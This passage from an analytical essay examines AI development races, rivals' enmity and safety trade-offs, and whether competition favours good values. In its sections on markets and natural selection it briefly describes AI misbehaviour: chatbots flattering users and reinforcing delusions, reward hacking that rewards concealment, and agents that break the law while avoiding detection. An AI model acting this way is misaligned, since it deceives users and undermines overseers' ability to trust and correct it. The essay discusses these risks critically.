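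In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams that know nothing are always the safest, and warned of a "curse of too much information". Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that learning its own capability never makes a state safer, but they find that learning its rival's can. A state that finds it is far behind may give up, while two states that find they are close may both cut corners on safety. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, making capabilities public increases the danger when *m* is above about 6 and reduces it below that.

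Another change concerns whose precautions count. In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing project may run dangerous tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety a weight *γ* and the loser's a weight 1 − *γ*. When states don't know their capabilities and the highest score always wins, each chooses

*s* = *μ*[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*).

With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, equal weights halve safety from 0.5 to 0.25. A state gains nothing from its own care if a hated rival wins, so a state that may lose takes less care. The second term in the brackets grows as enmity falls, and at very low enmity the penalty almost disappears. Enmity lowers safety in two ways. It makes winning more attractive, and it makes each side less willing to take precautions that might benefit the other.

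Groups can also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. By the same reasoning, if one group's beliefs lead it to fear a catastrophe more than its rival does, it would still be drawn into taking risks.

In a race that unfolds over time, enmity also affects when the danger is greatest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state cuts corners while still behind. The leader may then have reason to fear a rival that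 is nearly level more than one that has drawn level.

### What people do in a race game

Models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people recruited online behaved in a simple race. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward 1 step. Unsafe moved the player forward 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more units of money per round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round ended the game with probability 0.2. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, which the players shared if they tied.

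A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. If they had chosen it in half the rounds, the chance of a setback was half of a fixed maximum. The experimenters varied only this maximum, setting it at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression).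 When both had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player led reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296).

The evidence for the effect of the rival's last move is stronger than the evidence for the effect of being ahead. The latter is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. The estimated effect of a lead also changes sign if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data can support. Since the researchers found both patterns only after their predictions had failed, someone should repeat the experiment with these patterns as the registered hypotheses.

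We also learn little about enmity from this experiment, because the rivalry was the same for every pair. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in the race models hurts everybody. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game with language models as the players, and its treatments also differ in the level of private risk. No experiment seems to have varied enmity itself. An experimenter could do this without much difficulty by paying the loser a share 1 − *e* of the prize if the winner's project succeeded, paying both players nothing if it failed, and changing *e* from pair to pair. The prize could go to a political or religious cause that the loser opposes, which would make the game more like a quarrel over values. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that enmity makes rivals less careful rests on race models and a few historical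 cases.

### Races that allow time to respond

In the 2013 model each team makes one choice, but real developers can watch each other and change course, which gives them a chance to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

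If the danger is low enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does, and a firm that falls behind races to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible, so two equally selfish firms in the same situation might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Enough fear of a shared danger can therefore make even purely selfish rivals careful.

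The closest thing to enmity here is the rate *β* at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits. The firm's own progress raises them at a higher rate *α*. If the danger ahead of the safety line is a constant *λ*, two firms level at that line do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A higher *β* makes this condition easier to meet, because the more rivals hurt each other by advancing, the less they gain from advancing together. This compares only the two joint outcomes and doesn't show that hostile rivals would keep to a slow pace, but it suggests that a bitter rivalry can give both sides a reason to want to pace together.

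Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Firms that hope to restrain each other over several years therefore need to see what the other is doing. In the 2013 model, which covers a single decision, ignorance can instead keep people careful.

A second model from 2026 helps to separate the wish to win from other reasons for haste. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies as AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions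 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gap is only as believable as that scenario.

The companies in Gan's model hurry partly because they want the prize for finishing first, and partly because each bears only some of the harm that its own speed might cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%.

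If developers were competing for control over an AI's values, ending their enmity would be much like removing the contest. It would help a lot, but they would still go faster than is good for them collectively, because each would count only part of the harm it might do. In Gan's model, however, developers compete for commercial leadership, so a company could be happy with its rival's values and still want its rival's customers.

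### Whether AI development fits these models

All the versions of the 2013 model assume that safety slows a team down. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, questioned this in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. Customers may prefer companies that behave well, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. For example, a chatbot that ignores instructions is unsafe and hard to sell. If every precaution improved performance, a team that hated its rival would take more of them. But some precautions do delay a team, such as testing a finished system for two months before releasing it. The race models apply to those precautions, and a company whose product is safe enough for its customers may still skip them.

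In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because cutting safety may cause a disaster and the labs have better options. The 2013 formula partly supports this argument. The gain from winning is *se*, so victory is worth less as everyone becomes more reckless, and two teams with *μ* = 1 and no information never choose a safety below 0.5. But with small *μ*, private information or many teams, safety can fall much further. When *μ* is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

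Ord's better options include choosing at random who drops out. In the model, two teams that race with safety *s* each expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*/2). If they instead toss a coin and the winner builds the AI with total safety, each expects 1 − *e*/2. With *μ* = 1, no information and an enmity of 0.9, this raises each team's expected payoff from about 0.31 to 0.55. Even with an enmity of 1, the expected payoff would double. But the loser of the toss would have to stay out, and the devout group might not accept that a coin should decide what its grandchildren learn about God.

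AI may not be a race with one prize. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that let them rule others. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it suddenly began to improve itself at enormous speed. Otherwise, being two years behind means having slightly worse AI. If he is right, a group loses little by coming second, so *e* is low and, in the models, the group has little reason to cut corners.

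Alexander adds that even a group that lost such a race should not mind much, because AI that powerful would produce so much wealth that almost any winner who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live as they pleased. This is a good reply to someone who fears poverty or persecution, but it is less convincing for the devout group. If the group believes that abandoning the faith damns people, a future in which everyone is rich and free to abandon it is still terrible. Alexander himself expects people to go on disagreeing about who may have children and whether to allow endless artificial pleasure, but he doesn't think these disagreements are worth risking human survival for. In effect, he thinks *e* should be well below 1.

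Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a mistake even for the likely winner. AGI means AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, then change two of them. The payoffs are numbers that only rank the outcomes.

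| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haste lowers the value of a mutual race because it raises many risks at once, including nuclear war and the misuse of AI that works exactly as its owners intend. It also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Racing alone is also worth less because the leader's advantage may not last. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) address a similar argument to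 the American government. They say it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI.

The table does not quite support the conclusion by itself. Even in the last column, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That is plausible, particularly as they argue that no such race had begun when they wrote, and Rendall and colleagues still see little sign in October 2026 that China is set on racing to superintelligence. But a frightened government may not want to rely on its rival responding that way.

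The 0 in the bottom row reflects enmity, since it means that a state would rather join a dangerous race than let its rival win unopposed. If the state valued its rival's victory at 2 instead, holding back would be better if the rival raced and no worse if the rival did not, so the state would have no reason to race.

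## Which values competition favours

A group can win a race to build AI by taking more risks than its rival, or by giving up more of what it cares about, and neither shows that its values are good. Still, there is some reason to hope that a race would tend to favour good values, or at least widely held ones, which would make it easier to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition between firms has lowered prices and that competition in science and culture favours true and useful ideas. Competition between AIs might likewise leave people with the one whose values most deserve to win.

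### Winning by taking risks

In a simplified version of the previous section's race model, two groups have random capabilities between 0 and 1. The cautious group's safety level is fixed at 0.9 and the reckless group's at 0.6, whereas groups in the full model choose their levels in response to each other. The group with the higher capability minus safety finishes first, and its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level.

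- The cautious group finishes first only if its capability is more than 0.3 above its rival's. If we draw every possible pair of capabilities as a square with sides of 1, the pairs that meet this condition fill a triangle with two sides of 0.7. Its area is 0.7²/2 = 0.245, so the cautious group wins 24.5% of races and the reckless group wins 75.5%.
- The cautious group's values prevail if it wins and its project succeeds, which has a probability of 0.245 × 0.9, or 22%.
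- The reckless group's values prevail with a probability of 0.755 × 0.6, or 45%.
- The remaining 33% of races end in disaster, nearly always after the reckless group has won.

The reckless group's values are thus about twice as likely to prevail as the cautious group's. If the reckless group had also chosen 0.9, each group's values would have prevailed in 45% of cases, with disaster in the other 10%. By cutting its precautions, the reckless group wins more races, but more of its wins end in disaster, so its values' chance of prevailing hardly changes. The cautious group's chance falls by half, and the risk of disaster more than triples.

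The cautious group can respond by lowering its safety to 0.6. Each group's values then prevail in 30% of cases, and 40% end in disaster. If the cautious group values its rival's success at 1 − *e*, staying cautious is worth 0.22 + 0.45(1 − *e*) to it, and matching the rival is worth 0.30 + 0.30(1 − *e*). Matching is better if *e* is above about 0.48. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe both careless actors getting ahead and careful ones lowering their standards to keep up.

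The number of people who share a group's values makes no direct difference here. A large population may supply more money and engineers, which would help most in a contest that depends heavily on ability. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, differences in ability would matter more, and the cautious group would win 36% of races. Extra rivals would lower its chances, to only about 3% against four reckless groups (0.7⁵/5). More entrants can also make the race itself riskier, according to a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

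MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this kind of selection may favour "the least morally conscientious actors". That follows only if careless groups tend to have bad values, and the correlation is probably weak. A group may hurry because it sincerely believes its rival would oppress billions of people. Still, competition directly disadvantages concern for the people an accident would harm.

### What customers pay for

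Developers who are not racing for a decisive advantage still have to sell their systems. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people select technologies for usefulness, meaning how well the technologies satisfy their users' preferences. Training on human feedback selects for much the same thing faster, because it strengthens the answers people like without waiting for the market to eliminate a bad product.

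This process may produce flattery. Heylighen expects AI to become submissive and to please its users "slavishly", and warns that it may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. He cites reports of users who developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them. In a milder case, a chatbot might tell the young woman that she is right to refuse the marriage, then tell her parents that they are right to insist on it. Neither the devout group nor the secular group would gain anything, because each user would hear only their own opinion, with better arguments. Any outlook that requires people to hear unwelcome things about themselves would sell badly.

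MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the market to work better than this. They think people in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, though they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Whether it holds depends largely on whether customers can tell the difference. A programmer soon finds out whether a chatbot's code runs, but someone who takes its advice about marriage may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. So competition might reward models that are honest about code but flatter users about how to live, which is what the two groups disagree about. Neither paper measures how much flattery people will pay for.

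Competition for sales also gives more weight to the values of people with more money. Suppose that 100 million people in rich countries pay 20 dollars a month for a chatbot, and a billion people in poor countries pay 1 dollar. The richer customers bring in 2 billion dollars a month and the poorer ones 1 billion. If the company must choose one default answer about marriage, it stands to lose more revenue by offending the richer customers. This may be one reason models' answers resemble American opinion, but the supply of English text could explain the resemblance just as well.

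The effect should be weaker where a company can cheaply sell different answers to different communities, and stronger for anything the company builds into every version. The buyer may also not be the user, and a school or an employer will pay for an AI that suits its own purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an unusual example of the same problem, in which an AI's claims about itself depend on what is profitable. Companies that own AIs have a reason to train them to deny being sentient and to say they prefer servitude, whether or not this is true. Companies that sell AI companions have a reason to make them act as if they had feelings.

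### Natural selection among AIs

Some AIs may also become common because they are good at getting themselves copied, used or imitated. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases this argument on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. These conditions do not involve genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all of them.

- *Variation* means that individuals differ. Armies, companies and private users will want different AIs, with different goals and limits.
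- *Retention* means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Exact copying is unnecessary. Even a model that developers train from scratch usually inherits methods and data from its predecessors.
- *Differential fitness* means that some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of a successful AI, and competitors imitate it.

Hendrycks then argues that competition favours selfish AI agents, meaning agents whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Even if it seldom does so, it performs better on average, so other companies copy it.

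A small advantage is enough for one kind of agent to become dominant over many generations. If half of all agents are law-abiding and the others are copied 10% more per generation, the law-abiding share falls to 28% after ten generations and below 1% after fifty. Biological evolution would need centuries for this, but Hendrycks suggests that AIs could eventually produce new generations in minutes. Human designers would then have less and less influence over the AIs' traits.

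Lewontin's conditions, however, do not determine which traits spread. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, which vary, inherit code and compete for users. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better, and nobody thinks this competition made browsers alarmingly selfish.

Heylighen makes a similar point. Animals had to compete for food and mates, so evolution gave many of them a drive to dominate. People, by contrast, keep the AIs that serve them, which Heylighen argues makes AI the opposite of selfish. He also denies that AI has any drive to survive, since people and other machines supply its electricity and it does nothing to secure more.

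His argument works best where people choose which AIs to keep, can see what those AIs do, and suffer if they choose badly. A family that finds its chatbot has been lying can switch to another. Hendrycks's argument becomes stronger as AIs take over designing their successors, or when an AI can gain customers by only appearing useful. Heylighen himself discusses *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Training therefore selects for whatever scores well on the developers' measure of usefulness, which can include concealment if the measure doesn't detect it.

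Even if Heylighen is right, his argument should do little to reassure rival groups. It gives them a reason to worry less about the AI's ambitions, but the devout group and the secular group are worried about each other's ambitions, and an AI can be useful to a government that wants to dominate its neighbours.

### How competition can wear values away

In the cases so far, somebody's values win, but both groups could also survive and lose much of what they were fighting for. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls this *value erosion*. Just as competitors may cut safety to improve performance, they may sacrifice any other human value that slows them down. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he says more generally that when a practice gives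 one group an advantage, its rivals must eventually adopt the practice or lose their resources to that group.

The devout group might want its AIs to stop work on the Sabbath, and the secular group might want a person to review every decision an AI makes about a citizen's benefits. Both rules would slow the AIs' work. If a third group has neither rule and grows faster, the first two may drop theirs without changing their minds about religion or fairness.

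Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares this with the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, yet over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi calls such an outcome an *evolutionary future*, one that develops through competition in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and most people today would probably not go back to foraging.

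He lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are undesirable but advantageous. Several powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands once did because nobody could reach them. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then

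P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who puts each at 0.7 must accept a probability of at least 34%, provided that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI.

That result may be too pessimistic, because societies keep many disadvantageous practices for a long time. Assadi gives the example of tight restrictions on nuclear power, which he considers safer than fossil fuels. He replies that rich societies can sustain such choices and that technology now changes too quickly for selection to eliminate them, but neither condition is certain to last.

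MacAskill and Moorhouse add a reason why competition might favour kindness less with AI than it has so far. Governments and companies have needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they often benefited from treating them tolerably well. If AIs do the work, people may hand over one function after another to them, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody with power needs the rest of us. A group that insisted on human judges or human teachers would then spend resources on that preference without gaining any competitive benefit.

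Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, takes the worry further in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He asks whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage to "locust-like" ones that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A group that wants anything besides growth has to use resources on it that a locust-like group would put into growing.

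### Whether any group can copy the winner

The best general objection to all this is that wanting something besides growth need not stop a group from growing. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, adapts an argument from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. In Christiano's version, people with similar resources and an AI on their side could gain influence over the long-run future in any way that an AI with alien goals could.

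If this is right, a group's values need not determine its strategy. The devout group can build data centres, save money and make alliances as well as a locust can, and decide later how to use what it gains. A group that starts with 30% of the world's resources can expect to end with about 30% of the influence. Competition would then preserve the existing distribution of power, whether or not that distribution is good, and would not favour bad values as such.

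The argument holds best when the useful steps are much the same for everyone, property is secure, and each group's AI serves it equally well. It fails when the winning strategy involves doing what a group's values forbid. The cautious group in the example above can copy its rival's low safety, which makes their chances equal again, at 30% each, but raises the risk of disaster to 40%. Threats raise a similar difficulty because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, a group that values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, whereas a callous group can.

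Competition also favours groups whose values allow them to wait. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth that grows by 5% a year, but one gives enough to the poor each year to reduce its growth to 3%. After a century, the giving group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 13%. It could avoid this by saving now and giving later. But a faith that commands charity today would have to suspend that command for a hundred years, and the people who inherited the money might no longer feel bound by it.

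### Ending the competition

An early winner might not have to keep competing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could produce value lock-in. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but an automated army might never desert. A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and restore it whenever later versions became less loyal. It could also use surveillance to find dissenters early. People might even alter their own minds. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives the example of a zealot who chooses to become permanently certain of his religion.

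These tools would appeal to any group that fears its values will erode, since they could protect its way of life from both competitors and its own descendants. They would also make a rival's victory far more frightening, because the losing groups could not reverse it later.

Researchers disagree about how likely lock-in is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He doubts that one AI will suddenly overtake the rest, and adds that even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though a wait that long would hardly reassure the devout group. He also objects to MacAskill's wish for a central power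 strong enough to limit competition between values.

Lock-in by the winner of a race would stop the competition, but it would not undo the selection that had already happened. In the example of unequal caution, the reckless group's values are twice as likely as the cautious group's to become permanent. A group that expects to win may still consider lock-in no worse than continued selection, because its values would at least survive.

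Continued competition at least leaves some room to correct mistakes, because a society that goes badly wrong may decline while others watch. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that the rulers of a global totalitarian state, by contrast, would have no outside example of a better way of life. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

This advantage lasts only while the competition can still be changed. Assadi suggests that if technology stops advancing, the practices that are advantageous at that point might dominate indefinitely. Competition might also change what people want, so that by the time they can choose their future, they no longer miss what they lost. Permanent erosion could then be about as bad as a tyrant's lock-in, even if nobody intended it. But a group that fears erosion doesn't need to seize control of everything to prevent it.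 Assadi suggests that agreements among several powers may be more promising than a world government.

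## The argument that inclusion weakens the motive to race

Rivals could agree in advance that the AI will count everyone's preferences, whoever builds it. The argument that this would make them more careful has five premises:

1. Groups race partly because they fear how a rival's AI would treat their values.
2. Inclusive aggregation would make losing better for the group that loses.
3. Groups take fewer risks when there is a smaller gap between winning and losing.
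4. The leading group gives up little by agreeing.
5. Each group believes that the others will keep the agreement.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, inclusion might greatly help the losing group but require the leader to give up more than it is willing to. The race models mostly support the claim that groups are more careful when the gap between winning and losing is smaller, and the credibility of a promise to include the loser depends on what would stop a winner from breaking it. The remaining premises concern how much groups fear losing, how much inclusion improves the loser's outcome, and how much the leader must sacrifice.

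### Advice for an enemy

Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would leave people nothing to fight over, and he defends it with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who know how to make a superintelligence do what they intend. They want Islam to triumph but fear making a mistake that would ruin its future. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would refuse to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he might accept because he would want them to follow it too.

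Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the man not to trust his present opinions, and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and thought longer. They could not persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would ask him to consult everybody. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want the AI to look far enough ahead to reach the time when, they believe, everyone will accept Islam. He argues that they should follow the advice they would give an enemy, and says that he follows the advice he would give them.

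Yudkowsky deals similarly with "Dennis", who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else what to do about Dennis, but deletes the adviser's own name from any answer. People who can't claim the world for themselves have no reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between. They could still agree on an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially before it has given an answer.

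That last condition matters a great deal, because the devout group can sign expecting wiser people to find God, while the secular group can sign expecting them to stop looking. At least one group is wrong, and the agreement may break down when they find out. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and could only approve it or stop it. If the terrorists had such a judge, Yudkowsky would want many safeguards around the role. He would rather they imagined Islam triumphant than learned that everyone ends up an atheist and were tempted to interfere. A check meant to protect people from a faulty AI could therefore also restart the contest, by revealing the outcome to the side that loses.

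Many people might refuse from the start. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could reach a very good future together, suggests that most people today would probably dismiss this kind of reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves unpleasantly alien. The devout group may believe that people lose their faith through long exposure to clever arguments. Yudkowsky replies that if some argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would find it. This reply should satisfy believers who think that reason leads to God, but not those who think that faith is a gift or a matter of obedience.

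Yudkowsky also asks whether AI projects would have anything left to fight over if we ignored those that want to take over the world and those that don't fear their own mistakes. He considers only projects that would prefer not to give people a motive to fight, and says he doesn't know the answer. But these restrictions exclude most of the groups we should worry about. The thought experiment gives cautious rivals a reason to agree with each other, but does much less to reduce conflict in a race that includes someone like Dennis.

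### What an 80/20 split would change

Suppose the devout group and the secular group agree that the winner's values will have 80% of the influence over the AI and the loser's will have 20%. We can picture influence as a share of the world's resources, which the AI manages as the group with that share wishes. How much this agreement weakens the motive to race depends on how much each group values a small share compared with a large one.

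If a share *x* of influence is worth √*x* to a group, the winner's share of 0.8 is worth about 0.89 and the loser's share of 0.2 is worth about 0.45. Losing is then half as good as winning, so enmity *e* is 0.5. If a share is instead worth *x*, losing is a quarter as good as winning (0.2/0.8), and *e* is 0.75. If the groups split influence equally, *e* is 0 in both cases, since each gets the same whoever wins.

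For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(2*e*) if *e* is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. The last column of the table shows each group's expected payoff before the race, assuming complete control is worth 1 and having no influence is as bad as a disaster.

| Agreement | Value of a share *x* | Enmity *e* | Chance of disaster | Expected value for each group |
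|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | *x* or √*x* | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 80/20 | *x* | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 80/20 | √*x* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Equal | *x* | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal | √*x* | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both groups gain from every agreement in the table, even if neither is generous, because each gives up part of the prize for a better chance that there will be a prize.

But this is the most favourable version of the model. If each group knows its own capability but not its rival's, the 80/20 split lowers the risk only from 67% to 62% when a share is worth *x*, and to 56% when it is worth √*x*. Even a 51/49 split would leave a risk of about 35%, because small advantages would still set off successive cuts to safety.

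Letting the winner keep 80% also reduces the risk far less when there are more groups. With five groups that know nothing about capabilities, each loser would get 5%. If a share *x* is worth √*x*, enmity is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 73%, compared with 80% if the winner shared nothing. Removing the risk when there are many groups therefore requires something close to equal treatment. In this example, the winner could keep only about 28%, with 18% going to each of the others.

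Enmity falls to zero when the result doesn't depend on who wins, even if the shares are very unequal. Suppose a procedure counts every person equally and the secular group is nine times as large as the devout group, so influence is divided 90/10 whoever builds the AI. Neither group can then increase its share by winning, so neither has that reason to hurry. But the devout group must first agree to the procedure. If a share *x* is worth √*x* to it, a certain 10% is worth 0.32, more than the 0.25 it expects from an ordinary race. If a share *x* is worth *x*, a certain 10% is worth only 0.10, and the group would rather race. A small group with a good chance of winning may therefore reject a procedure that is fair to its members.

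### Agreeing before anyone knows who leads

Rivals could sign Bostrom's common good principle, a pledge to build superintelligence only for everyone's benefit, before they decide how to divide the benefits. *Superintelligence 28* points out that an early agreement is hard to arrange because few people yet think the project is important. One reader commented there that everyone would support the principle until somebody pulled ahead.

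Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people have a selfish reason to agree early. They adapt John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where, and most people benefit less from each extra dollar as they become richer, so it makes sense for them to insure themselves by agreeing to share the gains. Similar reasoning applies to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

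The race model suggests that an agreement can appeal even to a group that knows it is ahead. When capabilities are public, a leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and no sharing, its safety is 0.3, so the race is worth 0.3 to it. If groups value a share *x* at √*x*, an 80/20 split raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and the race is worth 0.6 × 0.89, or about 0.54. If they value it at *x*, the race is worth 0.32, which is slightly better than not sharing. But a leader that is ahead by 0.9 would refuse, because it expects 0.9 alone and only 0.89 or 0.8 with the agreement. Cynicism about whether a leader would agree is therefore justified for large leads, which are also the ones that might give a group a decisive advantage.

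Rivals who bargain late will also bargain from unequal positions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that compromises give more to those with more power, whether or not we approve. It cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two perfectly informed states should always prefer negotiating to fighting, on terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning a race that has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If the value of a share is proportional to its size, racing is worth as much as a guaranteed 40% share to the leader and a 10% share to its rival. Both would prefer any safe agreement that gave the leader between 40% and 90%.

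That leaves plenty of room for a deal, but groups could still race if they expect to settle their shares when an AI is nearly ready, on terms that reflect their power at that moment. Each advance before then would give a group a larger share, so they could race for bargaining power much as they would have raced for victory. An early agreement avoids this only if it fixes the shares, or a rule for calculating them, so that getting ahead no longer increases a group's share. A vague promise to benefit humanity doesn't do this, because it leaves almost all the terms to be negotiated later.

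Forethought gives another reason not to wait. While people are fairly poor, many would be content with things they soon have enough of, such as health and comfort. Once they are very rich and have these things, the things they still want may be ones they can never have enough of.

### What sharing would cost a very rich winner

The leader might give up very little by sharing if AI makes the world far richer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everybody on Earth 40,000 dollars a year. With the world's 2018 population, this would require output 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone abroad an excellent life. Whether the state gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*,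 after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity.

A share of 0.1% would make a losing group much less afraid of poverty, but it might not stop the group from racing. If a share of size *x* is worth *x* to the group, 0.1% only reduces *e* from 1 to 0.999. If it is worth √*x*, *e* falls to 0.97, and the chance of disaster in the no-information model is still 48%. To bring *e* down to 0.5, the group would have to value this small share about half as much as controlling everything. Someone who mainly wants a safe home and time with their family might well value it that much, but a government that hopes to shape history probably would not.

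Bostrom and colleagues restrict epsilon-magnanimity to values that people oppose mainly because of their cost. This would include monasteries, language schools and nature reserves, but not a rule about what every child learns, since no amount of money allows the same school to teach both that God exists and that he doesn't. Great wealth could give the devout group all the land and buildings it wanted, but it wouldn't settle what the AI should tell the young woman about her marriage.

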